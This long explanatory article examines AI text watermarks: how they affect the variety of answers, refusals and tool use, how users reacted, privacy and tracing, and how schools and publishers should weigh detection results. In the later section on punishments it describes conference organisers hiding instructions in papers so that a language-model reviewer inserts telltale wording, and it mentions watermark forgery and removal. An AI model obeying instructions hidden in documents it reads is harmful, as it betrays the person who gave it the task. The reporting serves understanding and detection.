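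This is better evidence than the Gemini thumbs ratings about how an answer reads, but it covers only one kind of writing. In Meta's automatic comparison, which used questions from the same two collections, the answers averaged about 150 tokens. Most people would judge a short explanation by whether it is clear and correct. Gruber is concerned with tone and exact shades of meaning, which matter more in a speech or a short story.

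Meta also ran 12 standard tests of mathematics, coding, general knowledge and common sense on Qwen3.5-27B. At a temperature of 0.6, the average score was 70.6% both with and without the mark. At a temperature of 1, it was 69.1% with the mark and 69.3% without.

Only the coding scores fell, by about two points. On HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems, the marked model solved about six fewer than the unmarked model at both temperatures. Sander and colleagues looked at the problems that only the marked model had failed. In every case, the model had written the function but left out the line that imports a standard component the function needed. When they repeated some of the tests with other keys and random seeds, the differences between marked and unmarked answers were no larger than the variation between runs.

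This may be more than noise. The choice between beginning with the import line and going straight to the function comes at nearly the same place in every answer, so the words just before it will often be the same. A single key could then push that choice the same way repeatedly. Other keys would push it the other way, so the average over keys would show no effect, but all the customers of a provider with one key would get the same push. This is only one possible reading of six failed problems. It would be worth testing on a real product, and the provider is best placed to do so because it can switch the mark on and off.

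### Repeated answers grow more alike

A better technical criticism is that marked answers to the same prompt resemble each other more than unmarked answers do. Keyvan (2026), in *AI text watermarking and quality loss*, found this in the 56-page supplement to Google's *Nature* paper. The supplement says that the method guarantees the quality of each individual response but does not necessarily preserve variety across several. It adds that less variety could "lower the overall quality" of a system that generates many responses and selects the best.

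This happens because the key stays the same. Without a mark, the software draws new random numbers for every attempt, but two marked attempts that have reached the same words get the same keyed scores, so the same candidates have an advantage both times. In the weather sentence, the chance that two unmarked attempts choose the same next word is 0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2², or 38%. With a one-layer tournament, it is 43% on average. When two words are equally likely, the average chance of a match rises from 50% without a mark to 56% with one layer and 65% with three.

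Small differences like these add up over a phrase. If an answer begins with five choices between two equally likely words, two unmarked attempts will make the same five choices about 3% of the time. With three layers, they will match about 12% of the time. The similarity should be strongest at the beginning, because both attempts start from the same prompt. Once the attempts have used different words for long enough to fill the context (generally four tokens in SynthID-Text), they get unrelated scores until they happen to use the same phrase again.

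Anthropic's comparison with Monopoly works for a single game. But if the players reused the same digits of pi in the next game, they would get the same rolls, even though each game would look fair on its own. So Keyvan is right that the mark does more than swap one set of random numbers for another, at least when the same prompt comes up twice.

A provider can't entirely remove this loss of variety while it uses a single key and needs the mark to be detectable. A detector works because the key partly predicts the words, and the part it predicts can't vary from one attempt to the next. Sander and colleagues at Meta, which developed TextSeal, measured the loss by comparing the wording of different answers to the same question. They varied the number of layers in SynthID-Text, a rival method, from 2 to 20 and found that it lost more variety than TextSeal for the same strength of detection. The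 entropy budget in OpenAI's textGrain directly sets how much variety to give up.

Keyvan also describes a small replication by Natzir Turrado, a technical consultant, who ran SynthID-Text on an open model with the settings from Google's paper. Turrado asked the marked model five times for an account of a memorable seaside trip. Four of the answers opened almost identically, with the writer's heart still singing or dancing at the thought of the "quaint coastal town". Three of the unmarked model's answers opened in different ways. This fits the explanation above, under which the openings should be the most alike. But it is only an anecdote, with one prompt and five answers, and unmarked models also repeat themselves a lot on requests like this one.

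The loss of variety affects someone who dislikes an answer and presses the retry button, but makes no difference to someone who asks a question only once. Keyvan gives the example of a writer who asks for a new ending to a sentence, rejects the suggestion and tries again. With the mark, the second suggestion is more likely to repeat the first.

The same applies to developers who run a model several times and keep the best result. Suppose an answer depends on one word, and the model picks the right one 30% of the time. The table shows the average over keys when the model chooses between a right and a wrong word.

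| | Right on a single try | Right at least once in five tries |
|---|---|---|
| No mark | 30% | 83% |
| One-layer tournament | 30% | 75% |
| Aaronson's rule with one fixed key | 30% | 30% |

The mark leaves the quality of each answer unchanged but makes five tries less useful than they would be without it. A test that rated single answers would therefore find no difference between the three rows. The actual loss could be a good deal smaller than in this example, because real answers depend on many words and different attempts soon diverge. Nobody outside Anthropic can calculate the loss for Claude without knowing how many layers it uses.

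Some people also ask a question several times and treat matching answers as a sign that the model isn't making things up. Keyvan points out that the mark makes this check less reliable, because the answers are no longer independent. In the earlier example about Newton's *Principia*, the model had a 30% chance of giving the wrong year. Three attempts would all give that wrong year 2.7% of the time without the mark, and 4.7% of the time with a one-layer tournament. Anyone who relies on this check could rephrase the question between attempts or use another company's model, which has a different key.

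How much the watermark affects brainstorming depends on how the user asks. Ten separate requests for a company name will produce more repeats under a fixed key. The effect should be much weaker in a single request for ten names, because each name follows different words. Keyvan suspects that the effect also reaches across different prompts, because texts on unrelated subjects share many short phrases. That follows from the method, since the same four tokens produce the same keyed scores for every user of the model. But the model's own probabilities will usually differ between two unrelated texts, which weakens the similarity, and Keyvan doesn't know of a test that measured this effect.

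He also found no sign that Google had asked human raters about variety. The thumbs ratings and side-by-side comparisons were about individual responses, as was Meta's blind comparison. The obvious experiment would be to show people a set of marked answers and a set of unmarked answers to the same request, and ask which set was more useful.

### Refusals and tool use

A watermark could in principle affect what an assistant does as well as how it phrases things. Whether a model refuses a request can depend on its first few words, and on a borderline request it may begin with "I can't" on one attempt and "Sure" on the next. A green list could make the less likely opening more common. A non-distortionary mark does not change the average refusal rate across keys, but a fixed key makes repeated attempts at the same request more likely to get the same result.

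Meta's results are similar. Sander and colleagues had GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, answer 6,000 questions in five languages with and without TextSeal. The model refused 0.7% of the questions with the mark and 0.6% without it. It answered in the wrong script, such as Latin letters for a Japanese question, 1.9% of the time with the mark and 1.7% without it. Neither difference was statistically significant.

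The model nearly always answered the ordinary questions in this test, so the comparison depends on roughly 40 refusals in each set. The test can rule out a mark that makes an assistant refuse everyday questions. It is much weaker evidence about borderline requests, where the model could either answer or refuse and the sampler has more influence over the outcome. Testing those would require prompts that the unmarked model refuses about half the time, and many keys, because a single key might happen to make refusals more likely.

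In the same experiment, the model used about 16% more tokens for its hidden reasoning with the mark than without, 240 on average instead of 207. The team attributes this to sampling variation, and they may be right, but the increase appeared in all five languages and deserves a follow-up. If it is real, marked answers would cost more and take longer, even if they were just as good.

Meta's 12 standard tests did not cover tool use, in which a model calls other software to search the web or edit a file. Most of a tool call leaves little room for a mark, because the tool's name and the request's format have to be exact. The model has more freedom in choosing whether to call a tool, which one to use, and what to type into a search box. A non-distortionary mark does not change the average odds of each choice. But an agent may reach the same decision point hundreds of times a day with the same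 few words before it, as in the HumanEval problems, and one key could then favour the same option each time.

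## What else do users object to?

The best-known figures on how many users mind a watermark date from April 2023, five months after ChatGPT's launch. OpenAI commissioned a survey of people around the world, in which supporters of an AI detection tool outnumbered opponents four to one. In the same month, it ran the survey of ChatGPT users mentioned earlier. Nearly 30% said they would use ChatGPT less if it had a watermark and a rival didn't, and 69% believed that technology for detecting cheating would lead to false accusations. *The Wall Street Journal* reported the results in August 2024, and Willison (2024) quotes the passage in *4th August 2024*. Another passage, which the news digest OODA Loop reprints, refers to "loyal ChatGPT users", so the user survey probably left out people who had only tried ChatGPT once or twice.

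The Verge's *OpenAI won’t watermark ChatGPT text because its users could get caught* attributes the problem to cheating, and some of the 30% surely had that in mind. But an honest user who expects false accusations would also prefer a rival without a watermark, and most of the users expected such accusations.

Later surveys have mostly asked people for their views as readers. Verasight's *Clear labels for AI-generated content have broad support* reports that about seven in ten of 1,509 US adults surveyed in the summer of 2025 favoured requiring clear labels on content that AI had generated or heavily modified. In April 2026, Just Capital polled 1,000 adults and 102 institutional investors. It found that 81% of the American public wanted companies to use a watermark to indicate AI content (*Why 93% of Investors Support AI Watermarking*, 2026). Many respondents may have pictured a visible notice,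 since ordinary readers can't detect a hidden pattern.

YouGov asked 2,014 British adults in February 2026 which uses of AI the press should disclose. 71% wanted disclosure when AI summarizes articles, and 60% when it generates ideas. Proofreading was the only use without a majority for disclosure, at 49%. None of these polls asked about watermarks in the answers people get for their own use, and someone who wants AI text labeled when they read it could easily object to a watermark in their own writing.

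*Claude AI Watermark* (Lawson, 2026) reports the closest thing to a poll on Claude's watermark. Lawson asked his newsletter's readers whether the announcement made them less likely to use Claude, and 106 of the 187 who answered (57%) said yes. They chose to take part, so the result is weak evidence about Claude's users in general.

### Did customers leave?

Forbes described the reaction in August 2026 as a "firestorm on X", according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Criticized For Adding Watermarks to Text that Claude Generates*. Business Insider found dozens of people on X who said they had cancelled their Claude subscriptions, and interviewed four of them. One was a freelance developer in the Czech Republic who uses AI for code reviews and translations. Like several others, he was mainly worried about what clients would think, which the next section discusses.

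These protests show that some people feel strongly, but not how many. Anthropic told Business Insider that overall cancellations had not risen. Gizmodo wrote that the reported cancellations might be "a blip" and that some people also gave an unrelated reason, a newspaper article about the past business practices of the chief executive's wife. Subscription Insider's *Claude Users Cancel Paid Subscriptions Over New AI Watermark* (2026) found no evidence that Anthropic was losing a significant share of its subscribers.

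Anthropic's statement is also weak evidence. It gave no numbers and came within a week of the announcement, when customers who had paid for the month had little reason to cancel right away. No later figures seem to have come out. They would be interesting because, since October, users outside the EU have had almost exactly the choice that OpenAI described in 2023, between Claude, which marks its text everywhere, and ChatGPT, which leaves their text unmarked by default. Cancellation figures would still leave out people who kept paying but used Claude less, which is what the 30% said they would do.

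Google has watermarked Gemini's text since 2024 without a comparable outcry. In *You Gotta Fight For Your Write*, M.G. Siegler, a former technology reporter, suspects that fewer people use Gemini for writing, and adds that Google had talked more about watermarking images, video and audio than text. If he is right, the size of a protest depends a good deal on who the customers are and how they learn about the watermark.

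### The announcement came before the explanation

Many Claude users learned about the watermark from a help page. In the version online on 12 August, Anthropic said Claude would embed an imperceptible watermark in its text without changing the meaning, quality or readability. It did not explain how, but promised "more detailed technical guidance" later.

John Gruber complained on 11 August that Anthropic hadn't explained how the marking works, calling it "infuriatingly opaque" in Daring Fireball's *Anthropic Posts ‘How Claude Marks AI-Generated Content’ Without Explaining How Claude Marks*. He presumed that Claude would insert invisible characters, as Siegler had before him. He had seen a claim that the mark was in the word choices, but couldn't see how that could be true if the meaning was promised to stay the same. The United Nations University worked from published research and came closer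 to the actual method, but it described a green list, which it clearly labelled as an inference.

So the delay did some damage, because people who had green lists in mind had good reason to expect worse text.

Anthropic replied on 14 August with the long explanation that named SynthID-Text. It describes what "future Claude models" will do, so users probably saw the explanation before they saw much marked text. That makes the fault poor communication more than secrecy. OpenAI avoided this problem in October by publishing its method, some test results and the main limitations together, before the mark reached ChatGPT.

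Michael Lopp, a software manager and author, objected in *RIP Claude* (Rands in Repose, 13 August 2026) that Anthropic could switch the mark on for older models without telling anyone, because it hadn't promised to announce each one. The company has since added a table of marked models to its help page, which largely meets the complaint. But as of 3 December the table gave no dates, so someone who used an older model in September couldn't tell from it whether their text from that month carries the mark. On the same page, Anthropic still promised the detailed technical guidance.

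### Private conversations carry the mark too

Siegler's main objection is that the mark is in all of Claude's text, including answers that never leave the chat window. He calls this "subversion at scale". He would have been less annoyed by a mark that only caught people who publish a model's essays under their own names.

A watermark is meant to let third parties identify where a text came from. When a person asks Claude about a rash or a quarrel with a sister and then closes the window, no third party reads the answer, so the watermark has no benefit to offset even a small drawback. Gruber makes the same point and says that only his own needs should affect the text a model writes for him.

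Anthropic doesn't address private use separately in its explanation. Its general answer is that the law requires the mark and that readers can't notice any difference. Article 50(2) has no exception for text that stays private, and a practical reason for this is that the sampler has to apply the mark while the model is writing, when nobody knows what the user will do with the answer. A person may paste a private answer into a report a week later, and the provider can't add the mark then without changing the words. To leave private chats unmarked, a provider would have to trust users to say in advance which ones would stay private. That would in effect give users an off switch, which a later section discusses.

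A watermark does little harm in a private chat, because the pattern reveals nothing unless someone runs a detector on the text, and nobody can do that with text they never see. Users can still object that they get less variety when they ask for the same thing again, and that a tool should serve only the person using it. Better engineering might reduce the loss of variety, but it can't settle the objection about whom the tool should serve.

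### Can users still trust the product?

Lopp had used Claude to edit, research and organise data for his books, though he says he never lets it write for him. After the announcement, he began building checks to keep Claude's text out of his projects, looking for another tool for writing-related work, and preparing to cancel his subscription. He was happy to keep using Claude Code to build software, because he doesn't claim to have written that code himself.

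His post lists five kinds of help that put a mark on text: synthesis, proofreading, translation, summarising and critique. He is broadly right about translations and summaries, where Claude chooses the words. Proofreading usually leaves too few of Claude's words to detect, and a critique affects his book only if he pastes in part of it. A Slashdot reader suggests avoiding even that by asking the assistant for a list of corrections and making them by hand in the original file.

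Lopp is angrier about his dependence on the company than about any one document. The company can change the product for everyone, offers no way to opt out, and was the only one able to check for the mark. Siegler adds that a change is worse when customers can't notice it, because they can't judge it for themselves. They have to take the maker's word for what it does, and may start to wonder what else the maker has changed.

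Anthropic answers that it disclosed the mark and that the mark has no practical effect on what Claude writes. The first claim is true. The pattern is invisible, but the company published the policy and named the method, which a firm trying to deceive its customers would be unlikely to do. The second claim has good mathematical support if Claude's version follows the published method, which outsiders can't confirm. The explanation didn't satisfy Lopp, who updated his post a day later to say that there was still no way to opt out and that the planned detector wouldn't distinguish text Claude wrote from text it edited.

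Distrust also leads people to suspect other motives. According to reactions collected by the Mac developer Michael Tsai, Gruber came to think by late August that the mark had little to do with European law. He suspected that Anthropic and Google wanted to recognise their own models' text and keep it out of future training data, since models can get worse when they learn from other models' writing. A provider with the key could use the mark for this. But Anthropic's timetable follows the legal deadlines closely, and OpenAI later left most of the world's ChatGPT text unmarked, which would be an odd choice if it wanted to filter its own output.

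Some of Lopp's readers disagreed with him. One saw no downside to the mark. Two others said they didn't want AI involved in a book even slightly, and one of them compared it to a pub watering down its beer. Readers like these would see a missing mark as a breach of trust.

### Could the mark identify the user?

Siegler says that as a reporter he used to make subtle tweaks to the wording of his stories to catch people who copied a scoop without crediting him. If his odd phrase turned up elsewhere, he knew the text had come from him, but not which reader had taken it. He adds that some companies use similar tactics in internal memos. If each employee gets a slightly different memo, the company can use a leaked copy to identify who leaked it. Two possible wordings at each of ten places give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 versions, enough for every employee of a fairly large company to get a different one.

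Some text watermarks can identify the user, and others can't. A mark with a single key for all users, like Siegler's tweaks, shows only that the text probably came from this provider's model. A mark that carries a number, like the memos, could point to an account, and thirty binary digits are enough to give each of about a billion users a different number.

The simplest way to build the second kind would be to give every user a different key. To find out who had produced a text, the provider would score it with all the keys. Testing a billion keys creates a billion chances of a false match, so to keep the overall chance at 1%, the provider would need a threshold with a false positive rate of one in 100 billion for each key. With the imaginary watermark from earlier, which makes 65% of tokens green, a text would need about 500 tokens to reach that threshold half the time, compared with about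 60 tokens for a single key with a false positive rate of 1%.

Researchers have also designed multi-bit watermarks, which encode a number in the text. *Invisible Entropy* (2025), a paper on watermarking text that leaves little choice of words, cites several. In a basic version, the key assigns each token to one of the number's binary digits, and that digit determines whether green or red tokens are favoured. The detector reads each digit from the more common colour among the tokens assigned to it. A 500-token text would have only about 17 tokens for each of 30 digits. With the same 65% mark, each digit would be read correctly about 90% of the time, but all 30 only about 4% of the time. At 2,000 tokens, all 30 would be correct roughly 85% of the time. Error-correcting codes could improve both figures.

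It is mathematically possible for a provider to trace users through an essay-length answer, but whether a particular provider can do so depends on how it has set up its watermark.

Anthropic says that nothing in the watermark "or its key" would let anyone recover information about the user, their organisation or their chats. Because this statement covers the key, it seems to rule out separate keys for separate customers as well as a hidden number. It also means that a company checking a document can learn that Claude probably helped with it, but not whether the company's own account was involved. Rijo reports a narrower assurance from OpenAI, that its detector doesn't identify the user or reveal prompts or conversations. This covers what the detector reports, but not what the watermark contains. The published textGrain algorithm uses only a key, the context and the model's probabilities,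 so it doesn't require information about the user. A provider could still run it with a different key for each customer, though there is no evidence that OpenAI does so.

Outsiders can't inspect either company's keys, but they could test whether each account has its own. As the previous section explained, marked answers to the same prompt resemble each other more than unmarked ones do, because they share a key. A researcher could send one prompt many times from two accounts, with the same model and settings and no stored memory. If each account had its own key, answers from the same account would be more alike than answers from different accounts. If they were equally alike, that would be good evidence that the two accounts shared a key. The test couldn't rule out a special key for a few targeted users, and it might miss a faint number spread over long texts. Nobody seems to have published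 such an experiment.

If Goedecke is right about the look-alike apostrophes that Claude Code once put into some Chinese users' requests, Anthropic has already hidden information about some of its customers in text. That explains why an assurance without proof may not satisfy everyone, though it isn't evidence that Claude's answers contain a hidden number.

A provider may not need a number in the text to identify a user. If it has kept the conversation, it can find the account by searching its records for a distinctive sentence. The watermark could at most indicate that the search was worth making. Writing style can also identify people, even when the text has no watermark. In April 2026, the journalist Kelsey Piper found that Claude Opus 4.7 could name her from 125 words of an unpublished political column, although she was logged out and using a private browser window (SFist (2026)). Piper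 has published a great deal for a model to learn from, so most people would be harder to recognise.

### What a check reveals

Checking a text for the watermark also raises a privacy question, because the key is secret and the person checking has to send the text to the provider. Tsai dislikes this, and also dislikes that the person gets back "an opaque result with no way to verify it".

The provider receives the full text being checked and can normally see which approved organisation sent it. This hardly matters for a published article, but a newspaper that checks a leaked memo shows it to an AI company and reveals that it has a copy. A school that checks an essay may send a pupil's name along with it. Removing names first helps, but the rest of the text can still be confidential. If the provider's own assistant wrote the essay, the company may also hold the conversation in which the pupil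 asked for it. The detector doesn't report that link to the school, but the company could use the submitted essay to find it.

Puccetti's study for the European Commission (2026) lists accessibility among the requirements for a good marking technique, defining it as how easily people can verify the technique and correctly interpret its responses. Today's private detectors are hard to verify. An approved tester can submit texts of known origin and measure the error rates, but can't check how the detector produced its result for one disputed essay.

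A detector that ran on the user's own computer would keep the text private, but with current watermarks it would have to contain the key, which would help people remove or forge them. Some members of Meta's TextSeal team, including Sander, are looking into alternatives, and *TextSeal2* cites a paper they wrote with Georgios Milis, *Could LLM watermark detection be public?* (2026). Until such an alternative is in use, other people can send a writer's text to a provider for checking, and the writer may never find out.

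## What does a positive result show about the person who handed in the text?

When a school sends an essay to a provider's detector, the result only helps the school decide whether the watermark's pattern is really in the text. Before the school can say that the student cheated, it also has to establish that the model wrote the text and that the student broke a rule.

Anthropic says that a mark can show only that Claude was probably involved at some point. It can't distinguish text that Claude wrote from text that Claude heavily edited. Whether a student did anything wrong depends on the course's rules on AI. Two students may use Claude to edit their essays and hand in text with equally strong marks, but if one course bans AI and the other allows it for editing, only the student in the first course has broken a rule.

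### Writing, editing, translating and quoting

| What the person did | Is a mark likely? | What a positive result would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Had the model write the whole text | Yes, in a few hundred words of ordinary prose | The model chose the words, though the ideas may be the person's |
| Had the model rework their own draft | Fairly likely, and more so the more it rewrote | The model chose a good share of the words |
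| Had the model correct spelling and grammar | Usually not | A false alarm, or more editing than the person realised or admits |
| Had the model translate their own text | Yes | The model chose the words in this language, and the person wrote the original |
| Quoted someone else's marked text | Only if the quotation is long, or the checker tests it separately | Somebody else used the model |

In August, many writers worried about using AI to proofread their work. The magazine Complex quotes Peter Harrell, a lawyer and visiting scholar at Georgetown, who thought that asking Claude to copy-edit his own writing would mark it as AI, "which seems ridiculous". The political scientist Maya Sen, who often dictates and has AI clean up the transcripts, said the change would make Claude a lot less useful to her.

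Harrell probably has little to fear if he asks Claude only for light corrections. United Nations University's *Provenance, Not Proof* correctly points out that Claude produces a cleaned-up document token by token, so the output can carry the mark even if every idea is the writer's. But when Claude copies a sentence, it gives the writer's own next word a probability close to 1, so that word can carry almost none of the pattern.

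Suppose Claude freely chose 30 of the 1,000 tokens in a letter, using the imaginary watermark that makes 65% of its tokens green. The letter would have four or five more green tokens than the expected 500, an excess too small to detect because luck alone typically moves the count by about 16. If Claude chose 500 of the tokens, the excess would be 75 and z would be about 4.7. Sen's transcripts probably fall between these two cases, and she can't know which of them would test positive.

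An AI translation carries the full watermark, whoever had the ideas. Monash Lens' *It's not cheating, it's quiet efficiency* gives the hypothetical example of a researcher who has Claude put their own findings into fluent English. The researcher's paper would carry the same kind of watermark as a list of stale productivity tips that Claude came up with. Few people would call the researcher dishonest, but a student who did the same in a language exam would be cheating.

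Quotation can pass a mark on to someone who has never used the model. Axios warned that press officers who write a release themselves and then have Claude clean up, translate or format it could stamp it with an AI signature. A reporter who quotes three paragraphs of that release then has the mark in her own article. A test of the whole article will probably miss it, but a test of each passage may find it. Removing the quotations before testing solves this problem. Co-written text is harder, because a shared document doesn't show which co-author used the model unless they kept earlier versions.

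*Watermarks are not the solution* (Earp and three colleagues, 2026) argues that even with perfect detection, academic publishers would learn little about who did the intellectual work. If a scientist spent two years on an experiment and let Claude write it up, the text would test positive, while an essay with no new ideas would not if a person wrote every word.

### How many flags would be right?

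Suppose a school checks 1,000 essays with a detector that finds 80% of watermarked texts and wrongly flags 1% of unmarked ones, which are roughly OpenAI's figures for short psychology passages. A model whose watermark the detector can find wrote 20 of the essays, and people wrote the rest. The detector flags 16 of the 20 and about 10 of the other 980. So about 62% of the flags are right, and about ten innocent students are under suspicion.

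If the model wrote 200 of the essays, the same detector catches 160 of them and wrongly flags 8 others, so about 95% of its flags are right. A flag is therefore much weaker evidence in a school where few students use AI.

A stricter threshold flags fewer unmarked texts by mistake but misses more marked ones. The table, like the earlier estimates, assumes that the scores of marked texts follow a bell curve.

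| False positive rate | Detection rate | If the model wrote 20 of 1,000 | If the model wrote 200 of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 80% | 16 caught, 10 wrongly flagged (62% right) | 160 caught, 8 wrongly flagged (95% right) |
| 0.1% | 53% | 11 caught, 1 wrongly flagged (92% right) | 106 caught, 1 wrongly flagged (99% right) |
| One in a million | 6% | 1 caught, practically none wrongly flagged | 11 caught, practically none wrongly flagged |

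The tradeoff is less severe for longer texts. OpenAI's detector found 95% of marked 400-token passages, and by the same reasoning it would still find about 81% of them at a false positive rate of 0.1%. Detection should be better still for a full-length essay, provided that the student didn't edit it much. A strict threshold is therefore practical for schools that test whole essays, but not for those that test single paragraphs.

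Running several detectors produces more false flags. If the school tries three providers' detectors, each with a 1% false positive rate, it will wrongly flag about 29 of the 980 unmarked essays instead of 10. With 16 correct flags, only a little over a third of all flags would be right.

The arithmetic also explains why a teacher's other evidence matters. In terms of odds,

odds after a flag = odds before × (detection rate / false positive rate)

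With the rates of 80% and 1%, a flag multiplies by 80 the odds that an essay is machine-written. If 2% of essays are machine-written, the odds go from 49 to 1 against to about 1.6 to 1 in favour, which is the 62% from before. If a teacher already had good reason to think the chance was even, for example because the student couldn't explain the essay, a flag raises it to about 99%. A flag is therefore much more useful for following up a well-founded suspicion than for screening everybody.

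All these percentages measure how often a flagged text really carries the mark, not how often a flagged student cheated. Suppose half of the 200 marked essays came from translation or heavy editing that the school allows. Then only 80 of the 168 flags, or 48%, would point to a broken rule. This is a realistic worry, because 94% of undergraduates in a British survey from this year used AI in their assessments, according to *Does ‘AI‑watermarking’ mean the party is over for cheating students?* (Bassett, 2026). As AI use becomes more common, a flagged text is more likely to carry the mark, but the flag is weaker evidence of misconduct.

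### Why a missing mark doesn't clear anyone

A negative result makes machine writing much less likely only if the suspected text came straight from a model with the right mark. In that case, a negative result from the detector with an 80% detection rate lowers the chance of machine writing from 50% to about 17%. After someone has replaced a quarter of the words, OpenAI's detection rate at 400 tokens is 17%, and a negative result lowers the chance from 50% only to about 46%. If the student used a model without a mark, the detector has nothing to find and the result is uninformative.

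Monash Lens warns that if people come to see the watermark as the authoritative test, users who know how to remove or avoid it will escape suspicion more easily than they do now. Ziv (2026) makes a similar point in *Why AI Watermarks and Detectors Could Backfire* about false confidence in content that passes as genuine. If a school treated a negative result as proof of honesty, the students it cleared would mostly be those who did their own work and those who had removed or avoided the watermark.

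### Punishments so far

As of early December 2026, no school, employer or publisher seems to have publicly disciplined anyone on the basis of a provider's text watermark. Few could have done so, because access to the detectors is limited.

The nearest case involved a different kind of mark. According to Library Learning Space (2026), the organisers of the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) hid instructions in the papers that they sent out for review. A language model that read such a paper would put telltale wording into the review. With some exceptions, ICML requires every paper to have an author who reviews other submissions. ICML's *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (2026) reports that the organisers flagged 506 reviewers and rejected 497 papers, about 2% of all submissions, because the reviewers connected with those papers had broken the rules on language models.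 Of the flagged reviewers, 398 had papers rejected.

That evidence was stronger than a provider's watermark would have been, because the wording showed that somebody had given a particular paper to a model. ICML's rules were also clear. Reviewers worked under one of two policies, one that banned language models and one that allowed some uses, and ICML's *LLM Policy* warned in advance that reviewers who broke the rules could have their own submissions rejected. Under the permissive policy, reviewers could give a submission to a model that protected its privacy, so the same wording might have come from permitted use.

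### Who can run the test, and who can contest it?

Universities wrote most of their guidance with style-based detectors in mind, and much of it is cautious. The University of Melbourne's *Turnitin's AI writing detection tool* says that a detector's result can't be the only evidence for an allegation. Staff may ask for drafts and notes, and talk to the student about the subject. Lakehead University's *Use of AI Detection Tools in Academic Integrity Investigations* strongly advises against using a detector's result as the only evidence. The University of Glasgow says that investigations should never rely on such software.

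Practice is less uniform. Moorhouse and Jia (2026) write in *Universities must help shut down the illicit AI detection economy* that some universities set explicit scores above which students may face disciplinary action. The law firm Steptoe warns in *AI And Plagiarism In Higher Education* (2026) that recent court cases show the risk of relying too heavily on AI detection tools. In another case that didn't involve a watermark, a student at the University of Houston-Downtown got an F for suspected AI use this year and won on appeal, according to Wallace (2026) in *Senior at UH Downtown prevails after being accused of handing in assignments*.

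A watermark is arguably better than the tools these policies had in mind, because its designers can calculate the false alarm rate. A very high score on a long essay is good evidence that the model chose many of the words. But the rule against relying on a single result makes sense for watermarks too, because the score doesn't show whether the model translated the essay or wrote it. The newsletter writer akesha reasonably suggests in *A watermark is not proof* that a mark may support a conversation with a student but shouldn't by itself lead to an allegation or a penalty.

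Some existing university policies would make it hard for a lecturer to run a watermark check, because the check means sending the text to the provider. Glasgow tells staff not to upload student work to detection platforms or other external systems, as this may break data protection rules. UT Austin's *AI Detection Software Guidance* forbids using third-party software to evaluate student work unless the university has a contract or purchase order.

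Access to the detectors is also uneven. Educational organisations can apply for Anthropic's, but OpenAI so far admits only approved researchers and expert organisations. A school may therefore be able to catch a student who used Claude but have no way to test for ChatGPT. Students don't qualify for either detector, so an accused student has to ask the school or another approved body to run the test again.

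A second run with the same text and the same key should give the same score. It can expose a mix-up of files, but not an unlucky match. To contest a result properly, a student would need more than a rerun:

- the exact text that the school submitted, and whether it included quotations
- the score and the threshold, where the detector gives them, and the false positive rate for texts of that length and type
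- a test of other work, including something the student wrote under supervision (an unlucky match is unlikely to happen again with different text)
- a chance to present drafts, notes and the document's version history, and to explain the essay in person

OpenAI's detector reports only whether it found a mark, so an accused student couldn't learn from it whether the text passed the threshold narrowly or by a wide margin. United Nations University mentions forgery as another possible defence. Researchers at ETH Zurich spent less than $50 querying marked models and could then put a fake mark on human writing with a success rate of over 80%. They attacked older schemes, so their result doesn't show that anyone can do the same to Claude or ChatGPT. Still, an investigator can't rule out forgery just because the score is high.

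At least one university has made the student's argument when it was itself accused of using AI. Library Learning Space describes the case, which comes from the body that handles student complaints in England and Wales. An MBA student complained that a detection tool had shown the feedback on their dissertation to be partly AI-generated. The university denied using AI and said that such tools "did not provide conclusive and reliable results".

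Clear rules would prevent some of these disputes. The University of Chicago's *Navigating Academic Integrity in the AI Landscape* advises teachers to say which uses they allow, such as brainstorming, outlining or drafting, instead of listing banned products. It also advises them to say how students must disclose AI use and whether they plan to run the university's detector. Bassett, who oversees academic integrity at an Australian university, would rather change the assessments. He wants at least one task per subject in which staff can verify who is doing the work, such as an oral presentation or a supervised practical. That avoids the evidence problem, though he admits that in-person assessment wouldn't work for students who study entirely online.

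### Clients, employers and publishers

Several of the people who cancelled Claude in August were worried about their clients. Most clients can't currently run the test. Anthropic gives some businesses access to check their own Claude output, not the work of freelancers or job applicants. If clients become able to run the test, the importance of a mark will depend on the contract. A marked translation is evidence of a breach if the contract forbids AI, but not if the client asked only for an accurate translation.

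Publishers increasingly ask authors to disclose AI use, and a watermark is a poor way to check those disclosures. In The Scholarly Kitchen, Todd Carpenter, who heads a standards organisation for publishers and libraries, lists the AI he used for one article: dictation software, automatic correction, Claude for criticism and fact-checking, and Gemini for a search. None of these tools wrote the text, so a detector would probably find nothing, even though a full disclosure would be long. He fears that readers will ignore the differences between such uses once there is a yes-or-no flag.

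The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) rejects papers whose authors used language models extensively without disclosing it. A watermark could help show that a model was involved, and the organisers can check whether the paper discloses this. They would still have to judge whether the use was extensive, which they can't determine from a score for the whole text.

ArentFox Schiff expects that a mark could also become part of the evidence in court disputes over authorship. People who register a work with the US Copyright Office have to disclose AI-generated content and describe what the human author contributed, so a strong mark in a work with no such disclosure would at least raise questions. Anthropic says the mark doesn't change who owns a text or who is legally responsible for it.

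### The fear of a permanent stigma

Some users fear that every text Claude has had any part in will carry a mark, and that anyone with such a text will be found out and disgraced (summarized in Bergmann, 2026, *LLM watermarks will be everywhere soon. Here's what you need to know*). Critics have called the mark a "scarlet letter", after the novel in which a woman has to wear a red A for adultery.

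Bergmann, who writes for IBM, thinks the comparison fails because readers can't see the mark, detecting it gives only a probability, and editing weakens it. He adds that Gemini's mark caused practically no controversy and that marks will soon be common. IBM has also signed the Code of Practice, so it has an interest in avoiding controversy over watermarks. The cryptographer Ian Miers, quoted in Complex, thinks the idea of "pure human text" already feels like a relic. If most office and academic writing carries some provider's mark, it will be hard to shame anyone for having one.

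These replies answer the idea of a public brand well, but they are weaker on permanence. A writer can edit out a mark before publication, but a published article keeps its mark as long as its words stay the same. Anthropic plans to widen access to its detector, and better detectors can find more in old texts if the provider keeps the key. Someone who publishes a marked article today can't know who will be able to test it in ten years, or what people will then think of AI help.

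The harm depends mostly on what people think a watermark means. Monash Lens warns that in the current backlash many will see one as a sign of wrongdoing, and quotes a commenter who thinks the only reason to object to watermarks is "to lie to people". Anthropic's help page explains why it is a mistake to treat a watermark as a sign of wrongdoing, but the United Nations University notes that a professor, a hiring manager or a court won't read that page before acting on a result. The providers could put the caveat in the result itself by replacing "watermark detected" with "Claude probably wrote, edited or translated part of this text", which is harder to mistake for a verdict.

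## Are some writers and languages treated worse than others?

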